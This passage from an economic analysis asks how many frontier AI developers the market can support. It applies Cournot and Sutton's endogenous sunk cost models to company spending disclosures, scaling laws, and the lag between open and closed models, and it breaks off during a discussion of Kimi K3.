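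Those results support Goldstein and Salib's view of competition but not one of their reasons for it. They argued that differences between products, such as Claude's personality or ChatGPT's skill at mathematics, would keep several firms in business. The card data show that consumers treat the services as increasingly close substitutes, which is good for customers but leaves firms less money for training. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) warns that rivals can all grow while the market expands, but fewer may survive once growth slows and capital becomes scarce.

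### Market power as a reward for innovation

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power may be good. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. A firm pays for research because success will bring it high profits until a rival's innovation takes them away. Innovation is greatest at a moderate level of competition, because a firm with no competition has little reason to improve and a firm with too much cannot earn back what it spent. Patents are based on the same idea.

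Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may be close to that point, with roughly four firms at the frontier and followers some months behind. They therefore oppose treating AI as a public utility, an approach in which the government accepts one dominant firm and controls its prices and quality. Because even leading experts disagree about where the technology is going, Goldstein and Salib would let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. If a natural monopoly did emerge, they would advise doing nothing, at least for now.

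Goldstein and Salib's argument requires followers to catch up quickly enough to prevent monopoly but slowly enough for the leader to profit. GPT-5 casts doubt on the second condition. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's products earned about $2 billion more than their serving costs during the model's four months as the flagship. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before its release. At that rate the lead would have had to last ten months to repay the research, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three. The research will also help later models, and investors may accept losses while revenue triples each year. Still, the faster rivals catch up, the weaker the claim that temporary profits pay for innovation.

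A separate reply is that more than economic efficiency is at stake. Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045, together about 6 per cent of a world economy much larger than today's. Competition holds their profit margins to around 1 per cent, so they have no market power, yet Goldstein and Salib call them "immensely powerful". Firms of that size could have great influence over governments, whatever their margins.

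The argument about innovation also leaves out safety. It assumes that faster progress is a benefit, which is disputable if the dangers of AI grow faster than people's ability to control it. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to that concern but treat it as separate from market power. They want governments to regulate the risks directly, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. This separation is reasonable if regulation works equally well with any number of developers. But if competition makes developers cut corners, or makes rules harder to enforce, the number of firms also affects safety.

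## The view that a few heavy spenders will share the market

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier and expect entry to get cheaper. Other forecasters expect the number of firms to stay about the same. They think the leaders will spend more on training as the market grows, and that any new entrant will have to do the same. Even a very large market would then have only a few frontier developers.

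### The comparison with cloud computing

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that a few firms would share the AI market rather than one monopolizing it. He said that monopolies such as Facebook usually come from network effects, while very high entry costs produce industries with a small number of firms. His example was cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" players, and he expects a similar number in AI. A newcomer to such an industry might have to invest $100 billion and also bet on matching the incumbents' skills, and its arrival would lower the profit margins that attracted it.

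Amodei has a stake in this forecast, because his company would be one of the few and its investors want to hear that profits can last. People who invest in AI companies have a less direct stake. One such investor, Elad Gil, lists seven core developers of language models in *AI Market Clarity* and calls three or four of them clear winners that drive most of the industry's spending. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj have no such stake but also expect a concentrated market, because incumbents control the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that an entrant needs in addition to knowing how to build a good model.

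High entry costs don't by themselves explain why the number of frontier developers would stay at three or four. Amodei finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030, and a market that size could support many entrants spending $100 billion each.

### How many firms a fixed entry cost allows

Suppose N identical developers sell the same product, and customers spend a total of S on it whatever the price. Each developer chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, and Amodei used the same term for the outcome he expects.

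If the developers sell Q units in total, the price is S/Q. A developer selling q of them earns Sq/Q − cq before its fixed cost, where c is the cost of serving one unit. Selling one more unit brings in the price but also lowers the price of everything else the developer sells. It therefore stops expanding when

(S/Q)(1 − q/Q) = c.

Since the developers are identical, q/Q is 1/N. The gap between price and serving cost is then 1/N of the price, and each developer has revenue of S/N, so it earns S/N² before its fixed cost F. New firms enter until that only just covers F:

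S/N² = F, which gives N = √(S/F).

With the earlier figures of $330 billion for S and $10 billion for F, N is 5.7. Five firms can make a profit, but all of them would lose money if a sixth entered. The earlier method found room for three firms at a margin of 10 per cent over cost and 5.5 at 20 per cent, but it gave no way to choose between the margins. Free entry determines the margin, because 5.7 competing firms would charge about 21 per cent more than the cost of serving.

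A market four times as large supports only twice as many firms, because each new competitor lowers everyone's margins. Still, if entry costs stayed the same while the market grew a hundredfold, Amodei's three or four firms would become thirty or forty.

### When firms choose how much to spend

The economist John Sutton explained why this often doesn't happen in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which built on his earlier work with Avner Shaked, including "Natural Oligopolies" (1983). Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others, such as research and advertising, are endogenous, meaning that firms choose to raise them to make a better product than their rivals.

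In Sutton's model, firms first decide whether to enter, then how good to make their product, and finally how much to sell. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality for its price. Quality u costs u^b, which a firm pays once, however many customers it has. If every rival offers quality u and one firm offers v, that firm earns

S[1 − 1/(v/u + 1/(N − 1))]²

before paying for quality. This is S/N² when v equals u, and it rises if the firm pulls ahead. Each firm keeps improving its product until a little more quality would cost as much as it brings in. Once they have all done so, each is spending

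F = (2S/b)(N − 1)²/N³.

Spending on quality is now proportional to the size of the market. Free entry again requires F to equal S/N², and when we set the two equal, S cancels out:

N + 1/N − 2 = b/2.

A larger market offers a bigger reward for having the best product, so firms spend more on quality, and the extra spending keeps out firms that would otherwise have entered. Three firms can cover their costs if b is 4 (N is about 3.7), and six can if b is 10 (N is about 6.9).

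| Customer spending a year | Firms if F stays at $10bn | Firms if b = 4 (spending on quality by each) | Firms if b = 10 (spending on quality by each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330bn | 5 | 3 ($24bn) | 6 ($8bn) |
| $1,320bn | 11 | 3 ($98bn) | 6 ($31bn) |
| $3,300bn | 18 | 3 ($244bn) | 6 ($76bn) |

Each of the three firms in the $330 billion market earns about $37 billion after serving costs, and keeps $12 billion of that after paying for quality. A fourth firm would still stay out, because with four firms each would earn only $21 billion after serving costs and spend $23 billion on quality. Amodei described this situation, in which incumbents make decent profits but an entrant would eliminate the profits that attracted it.

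Ford and Stern (2011) show in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* that firms in a small market offer only the minimum quality, so the square-root formula applies until the market reaches a critical size and firms begin to compete on quality. In their example, N peaks at about 3.2 and then gradually falls towards 2.6 as the market grows further. Prices rise a little as firms leave, but quality rises much faster, so customers get more for their money despite having fewer suppliers.

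### Diminishing returns make room for more firms

The exponent b measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. Doubling quality costs 16 times as much if b is 4, and about 1,000 times as much if b is 10. Steeper costs discourage the leaders from outspending one another, so each firm's budget stays smaller and the market can support more firms rather than fewer. For AI, the faster the returns to training spending diminish, the more frontier developers the market can support.

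We can't determine b from scaling laws alone, because they predict a model's error, whereas u measures what customers will pay. A model with twice the u can sell for twice the price. Two models with nearly the same error could have very different values of u if the better one can finish a job that the other can't. The eightfold price gap between closed and open models on OpenRouter suggests that small gains in performance can be worth a lot, even if other factors explain part of the gap.

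Amodei describes the returns to training as log-linear, with each tenfold increase in spending adding about the same amount of capability. The effect on the number of firms depends on how much more customers will pay for each step in capability. If each step raises what they will pay by the same amount, b rises as models improve, and every tenfold increase in a developer's spending makes room for roughly one more firm. If each step raises it by the same percentage, b and the number of firms stay constant. Neither case produces the rapid growth in the number of firms that a fixed entry cost would.

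Amodei also infers from log-linear returns that a developer will put a moderate share of its business into training, rather than 5 or 95 per cent. Sutton's model similarly implies that spending on quality rises in step with revenue. With three firms and b at 4, that spending is 22 per cent of revenue. In Amodei's made-up example, a developer buys $100 billion of compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, trains with the other half and keeps $50 billion as profit. Serving costs are a third of revenue in this example, but would be two thirds in the simple Cournot model with three firms. Something besides the small number of competitors must therefore be holding prices up in his example, and Amodei says that models differ from one another more than cloud services do.

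The industry isn't yet near such a balance. OpenAI's research spending in 2025 was probably larger than its revenue. Amodei's explanation is that a company may lose money even while each model earns back its own cost, because it is already paying for a successor that costs ten times as much. He expects the growth in spending to level off, since compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that might grow by 10 to 20 per cent.

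Until then, developers have to order data centres a year or two before they know what demand will be. Amodei said that a company that bought $1 trillion of compute a year but earned only $800 billion in revenue would go bankrupt. This risk somewhat limits how much developers spend to compete, but a wrong forecast could also force out a developer that the market had room for.

### Where the model fits AI badly

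Sutton's formula assumes that firms are identical, that quality has only one dimension and that nobody can copy a rival's work. None of these assumptions fully holds in the AI industry.

Developers differ in what they pay for chips and in how long their backers will tolerate losses. A firm with lower costs gains more from each improvement and leaves less room for rivals, so the formula may overestimate the number of developers. Models can also be better or worse in many ways. Amodei says that models are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles, and the CCIA study found that most companies use several model families. If developers can lead in different fields, the market may support more of them than the formula predicts.

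Imitation weakens this argument the most. In the model, a firm that wants to match its rival's quality has to pay the full u^b. If followers can match it months later for a fraction of the cost, they take some of the revenue that would have paid for the leader's research. The leader then has less reason to spend heavily, unless most of the revenue comes from work that only the newest model can do. Amodei mentions an extreme case where AI systems can build other AI systems and this ability spreads through the economy. He thinks this would remove every company's advantage, not just those of AI developers, but that it is far in the technological future.

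The exact number of firms also depends on details of the model that nobody can check. If firms choose quality and output at the same time instead of one after the other, the result becomes N = 1 + b, which gives five firms for b = 4 and eleven for b = 10. Market size doesn't appear in that formula either, so the prediction that the number of firms stops growing with the market is more robust than any particular value of N.

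### Salt, frozen food and supermarkets

Sutton tested his theory on 20 food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them hardly advertised and the other 14 advertised heavily (Fariñas 2009, *El análisis de la estructura de los mercados*). In the model, advertising works like quality if it makes people willing to pay more.

The American frozen food industry developed as Sutton's theory predicts. Many firms entered in the 1930s, competition in advertising cut the profits of mid-ranked firms, and a few with strong brands remained. But salt and sugar also became highly concentrated in some countries without much advertising. Their plants were expensive relative to the size of the market, and price cuts during slumps led to closures and mergers. A small number of firms is therefore poor evidence for Sutton's mechanism. The better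 test is whether the number stays small in a much larger market.

Ellickson (2000) ran that test across American cities in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*. Supermarkets compete by building bigger stores with more products, while small grocers compete mostly on location. Ellickson estimated the lowest share of sales that the four largest firms could have in a market of a given size. For supermarkets, this share levelled off above 30 per cent however large the city, while for small grocers it fell below 10 per cent. The supermarket figure was stable between 1972 and 1998, although the leading chains changed a good deal.

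Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes AI market leaders rising and falling every few months. The supermarket results suggest that this turnover can continue without the number of leaders growing. Such rapid turnover is unusual, though. In a later study of 45 Japanese industries over 23 years, which Fariñas also describes, Sutton found that leaders kept their position longer than random changes in market share would predict.

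Ellickson found signs that supermarkets weren't heading for monopoly either. Where rivals' stores were 10 per cent larger, a leading chain's own store was about 2 per cent larger, after allowing for the chain's usual store size. The chains responded to a rival's investment by investing more themselves rather than retreating. AI developers' reactions to one another's training budgets could similarly indicate whether their market is heading for monopoly.

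Research matters more than advertising in AI, so the chemical industry is a closer comparison than food. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, Marín Uribe and Siotis (2002) measured research intensity in narrowly defined chemical markets and found strong support for Sutton's theory. However, AI developers have no protection as strong as the patents that chemical companies can often get on new molecules.

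All this evidence concerns a minimum level of concentration, which can be fairly low. Four firms that together have 30 per cent of sales average 7.5 per cent each, which leaves room for a dozen or more firms of that size. The tests make it plausible that a growing AI market won't split into ever more developers, but they give much less support to a figure of "three, maybe four".

### Two questions and four scenarios

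*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by how interchangeable AI models will become and how much a competitive one will cost to build. The four resulting scenarios also help to place the three views.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Is capital a high barrier? | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Lasting competition, with many cheap suppliers |
| Specialized Frontiers | General-purpose models largely are, specialised ones aren't | No | Lasting competition, with different leaders in different fields |
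| Brent Crude AI | Yes, like barrels of oil | Yes | A few very large producers, or one natural monopoly |
| Big AI | No | Yes | A few heavy spenders, or one firm if its lead keeps growing |

The falling entry costs that Goldstein and Salib describe lead to the first two scenarios. Amodei's forecast fits the Big AI scenario, the only one that Gahntz thinks would justify frontier developers' very high valuations. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios.

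Whether one firm dominates or a handful share the market depends on whether the leader can prevent others from catching up, most likely by using its own models to speed up its research. Answering the two questions doesn't settle this, because both outcomes need a high capital barrier.

Sutton's model also shows that whether customers find today's AI models interchangeable is a separate question from whether they would switch to a better one. The firms in his model all end up with products of equal quality, but they keep spending heavily because customers would leave any firm that fell behind. Egan and colleagues' card data show AI customers both treating current models as much the same and switching as soon as a better one appears. If that continues, AI could combine the similar products of Brent Crude AI with the rising training budgets of Big AI. Developers would lose their reason to spend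 on training only if customers stopped caring about better models.

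## What frontier training costs and what it buys

In Sutton's model, the number of firms depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. Applying it to AI requires figures for what developers spend on their models and how much the models improve with more spending. Company accounts have recently made the spending much clearer, but the improvement is harder to measure.

### The final run and the research behind it

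Most older cost studies price only the final training run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson get a faster rate, about 3.6-fold a year, by dividing the fivefold yearly rise in large models' compute between 2010 and 2022 by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies the cost by about 80 and the higher one by almost 600.

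Final runs are the smaller part of the research bill, as Denain and Wu found at three companies.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | about $480m |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write), tests of new ideas and models that were never released. The two Chinese companies disclosed their total research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the released models, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Without its video models, MiniMax's higher share falls to about 12 per cent, close to the other two, although the total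 still includes the research behind those models.

For a newcomer, the entry cost is the research rather than the final run, because it must first choose the data, the design and the training method, and it can test most of these choices only by training models. Even experienced developers get very uneven results. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared models from the same developer, adjusting for release date, and found that those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A newcomer with money for only one run would be taking a big gamble, though it can skip some of the research by learning from the leaders.

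The estimate of efficient size depends heavily on which spending counts as fixed cost. At a markup of 10 per cent, a firm needs sales of eleven times its fixed cost to break even. If OpenAI's fixed cost in 2024 was the $480 million it spent on final training runs, it needed about $5 billion of sales, which it comfortably exceeded in 2025. If its fixed cost was all $5 billion of research compute, it needed $55 billion.

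### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. The statement and its later amendments give the best recent figures for a frontier developer.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6bn | about $6.8bn (estimate) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $8.9bn |
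| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1bn | part of $34bn total costs |

The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the third-quarter figures and 2025 revenue come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. Epoch AI made the 2025 compute estimate from press reports, putting research at $4.1 billion and serving at $2.7 billion. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

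In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's spending grew from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

All these totals mix research and training with serving, so none of them is the fixed cost F in the formulas. If research still took 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute, as it apparently did in 2025, F would now be about $24 billion a year before salaries. An efficient firm would then need annual sales of about $260 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. These estimates are probably too high, because serving's share of compute has likely grown as customer use has soared.

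The totals do not support one premise of the single-winner view, that training costs grow faster than the market. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its compute expense was 4.3 times as high. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. Its compute spending is growing about as fast. Recent growth therefore gives no reason to expect room for fewer developers. However, part of Anthropic's growth may have come at OpenAI's expense, and Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute slipped in the third quarter.

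The developer with the most compute did not take the most revenue either. At the end of 2025, OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind, and Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August.

### Commitments of $518 billion, $800 billion and $895 billion

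Reports of how much compute Anthropic has promised to buy differ by almost $400 billion, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | September 2026 | Compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel, from a prospectus that Reuters saw before the public filing |
| About $800bn | October 2026 | One reader's rough total of compute commitments, from the first public filing |
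| $895.4bn | November 2026 | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |

The lowest figure comes from Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, and the middle one from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic left the combined total blank in its October filing. It added the total a week later in the first amendment, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The $895.4 billion includes short-term deals, leases that haven't started yet and contracts Anthropic signed after the end of September. OpenAI has a comparable total of $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

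None of these figures is a yearly cost. Anthropic expects to pay about half of its total before 2031, including $69.8 billion within 12 months, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The contracts pay for serving as well as training, but they still make entry harder because capacity costs less on long contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more". A newcomer without revenue would struggle to sign a contract running to 2045, so it would have to pay the higher short-term price or build its own data centres. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

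Money hasn't yet been the main limit for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

### What ten times the compute buys

The usual scaling law is

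L = E + A × C^(−a).

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen, and C is the number of arithmetic operations in its training. E is the error that would remain however large C became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss, A × C^(−a), is the reducible error. Researchers estimate A and a from experiments. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential early version of this formula in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022 after finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

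Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−a), where a is the scaling exponent. If a is 0.05, this removes about 11 per cent of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error would take 2^(1/a) times the compute, which is 2^20, or about a million. Gundlach and colleagues give an exponent of 0.057 for Kaplan's law and use 0.155 for a Hoffmann-type law.

| Exponent a | Reducible error removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible error |
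|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.057 (Kaplan) | 12% | 190,000 times |
| 0.155 (Hoffmann) | 30% | 87 times |

Goldstein and Salib's argument that followers stay close to the leader relied on an exponent of 0.05. At that exponent, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a reducible error 12 per cent higher than the leader's, but an exponent of 0.155 raises the gap to 43 per cent, which is a much more serious disadvantage.

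The gain looks smaller if we include the error that no model can remove. Gundlach and colleagues use a version in which this error, E, is 1.7 and A is 1,070. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations then cuts the reducible error from 0.143 to 0.100, but total loss only from 1.84 to 1.80, or about 2 per cent.

Test scores have the same problem. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that among the largest models, ten times the compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the paper's curve of scores levels off near 95 per cent, so for a model that scores 90, two more points are 40 per cent of the improvement still possible.

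Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a hypothesis that longer reasoning can substitute for training, so that doubling the training compute and halving the compute for each answer would leave performance the same. The two affect economies of scale differently, because training is a fixed cost, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every request.

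### Why a small fall in error can be worth a lot

Suppose a job has n steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single mistake ruins the job. The model then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest job it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error per step doubles that length. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to connect a model's error with the length of the tasks it can do.

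If ten times the compute cuts the error per step by 30 per cent, from 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, the chance of finishing a 100-step job rises from 37 to 50 per cent. The chance of finishing a 500-step job rises more than fourfold, from 0.7 to 3 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but they show how a modest improvement can let a model do work that the previous one nearly always failed at.

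Average error can also obscure improvements in important skills. Very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so learning arithmetic barely changes a model's average loss. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the few tokens that depend on them.

Customers pay much more for better models. Sacra lists Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Part of the difference presumably covers the cost of running larger models, but a customer who pays five times as much per token must expect the better model to save at least the extra cost in time, checking or failed attempts.

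### Compute or private know-how

If the best models come mainly from secret methods, a clever team could lead with a modest budget, or one firm could keep a method that nobody else discovers. Any firm with enough money can reach the frontier if the best models come mainly from compute, but few firms will have that much money.

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed each model's MMLU-Pro score on its training compute, release period and developer. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so that improvement near the top of the scale doesn't look artificially small. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 69 per cent. They treat the developer's effect as its "secret sauce" and attribute whatever remains to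 the individual model.

Across all the models, compute explains about 32 per cent of the variation in scores and the developer about 14 per cent. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Compute matters far more at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used almost 5,000 times as much compute.

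| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

In this calculation, compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. Private methods made a much bigger difference to small models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a firm is unlikely to stay dominant unless it has better access to compute than its rivals.

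The large negative entry for the individual models calls for caution because GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute would predict. A separate regression in the same paper, limited to large models from major developers, estimates a gain of only 0.47 from ten times the compute. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for about 1.7 of the total gain of 2.5. Compute would still be the largest contributor, but shared progress and private methods would matter too.

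In the same regression, the estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all lie within 0.4 of one another. By these estimates, a developer using the worst methods in the group would need at most about seven times as much compute to match one using the best. The estimates are too imprecise to rank the five developers reliably, and they show no sign that one firm has a secret that keeps the others from catching up.

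Some of the compute figures are also outsiders' estimates, because developers rarely disclose the size of their large closed models. Leaving those models out doesn't change the main result. The study excludes reasoning models, which use a lot of compute while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

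The study also counts only the compute that trained each released model. Developers use most of their research compute on experiments, which is how they find their private methods. A rich developer can therefore buy know-how as well as larger training runs, so the study probably understates the importance of money.

### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will eventually catch up. They compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts with the same budget but increases it 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold a year. After t years, the meek developer's reducible error is A(3.9^t × C₀)^(−a), where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. The leader's error follows the same formula, with 14 in place of 3.9.

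Their formula and constants give the results below. The last column divides the meek developer's reducible error by the leader's.

| Years | Leader's spending compared with the meek developer's | Difference in loss | Ratio of reducible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7.2 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both models approach the same minimum loss. With Kaplan's smaller exponent, it peaks after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real models. The best cheap models had been catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, but when they compared models by size, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call that comparison inconclusive.

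They accept that the argument may apply only to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. A model that practises on problems or learns from data that other models generate can acquire skills beyond those in the text. In a contest, even a very small advantage may be enough to win most of the time.

The paper by Fogelson and colleagues, who include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of job a model can finish has no obvious limit and rises much faster than that. This length is inversely proportional to error, so the last column of the table also gives the ratio between the lengths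 of job the two models can finish. After ten years the leader's model can finish jobs seven times as long as the other model can, although the difference in loss has more than halved.

Both kinds of measure matter. A cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program, but a company that wants to hand a month of programming to an AI gains from every improvement. Fogelson and colleagues expect AI to be widely available for some kinds of work and concentrated among a few rich developers for others. They also note that a customer who always buys the best model will choose the leader's model, however small its lead becomes.

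### From the scaling law to the number of developers

Suppose a serious rival always spends a third as much as the leading developer and uses equally good methods. With an exponent of 0.155, its reducible error stays 19 per cent higher than the leader's, and the jobs it can finish stay about 16 per cent shorter. The returns to compute therefore seem too weak for a leader that spends two or three times as much as its rivals to pull far ahead, though strong enough to exclude firms with very small budgets from the most demanding work. That favours a few heavy spenders over a single winner, provided the leader gets no extra benefit from using its own models for research.

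Sutton's exponent b, which measures how steeply the cost of quality rises, gives a rough estimate of how many heavy-spending developers the market can support. Suppose that customers pay in proportion to the length of job a model can finish, and that research spending rises in proportion to training compute. Then b equals 1/a, where a is the exponent relating job length to training compute. If a is 0.155, b is about 6.5 and the market can support five developers. If a is 0.05, b is 20 and the market can support eleven. But if doubling the length of job makes a model four times as valuable, b in the first case falls to 3.2 and the estimate drops from five developers to three.

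How much customers will pay for better models therefore matters at least as much as the scaling exponent, and much less is known about it. The most useful evidence would be each developer's revenue from its newest model compared with its older ones, which would show how much of the market a developer loses by falling slightly behind. Fogelson and colleagues also consider revenue a singularly important measure of capability.

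Data on how developers divide their compute between experiments, final runs and serving would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measurements meant to help the public track frontier developers. If several developers published their compute allocation and revenue every year, economists could estimate F directly and see whether it rises in proportion to the market, as Sutton's model predicts.

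## How quickly cheaper followers catch up

Sutton's model leaves out imitation, which AI developers can often rely on if they are willing to wait. A fast follower matches what the leaders could do some months earlier, and does so at lower cost. The shorter the wait and the bigger the saving, the less time a leader has to earn back what it spent on research.

### Three months or eight

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from January to late May 2026. It took the open model with the highest score on its index, which combines many tests, and counted back to the last date when no model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than every model released by that date. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, above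 OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Gemini 3 Pro was then five months old, so K2.6 was five months behind by the stricter rule. K2.6's score has a margin of error of several points, so under the looser rule it can count as level with somewhat newer models.

Other measurements of the lag vary a good deal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can finish. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in the skills needed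 for cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for October 2026.

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 of them and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Tuning models to public tests would produce that pattern. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low for the same reason, and also because leading labs don't release all their best models.

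The lag shows no clear trend. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a line through one index and found that the gap would close on 3 December, the day for which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. But the average lag Dborin found across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. Even if the lag in months stays steady, the gap in capability can grow. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier has improved about 90 per cent faster since April 2024, so a four-month lag now represents about the same capability gap as a lag of nearly eight months did before.

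### Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In a broader ranking of written answers, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, at a 40 per cent lower price. American officials had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

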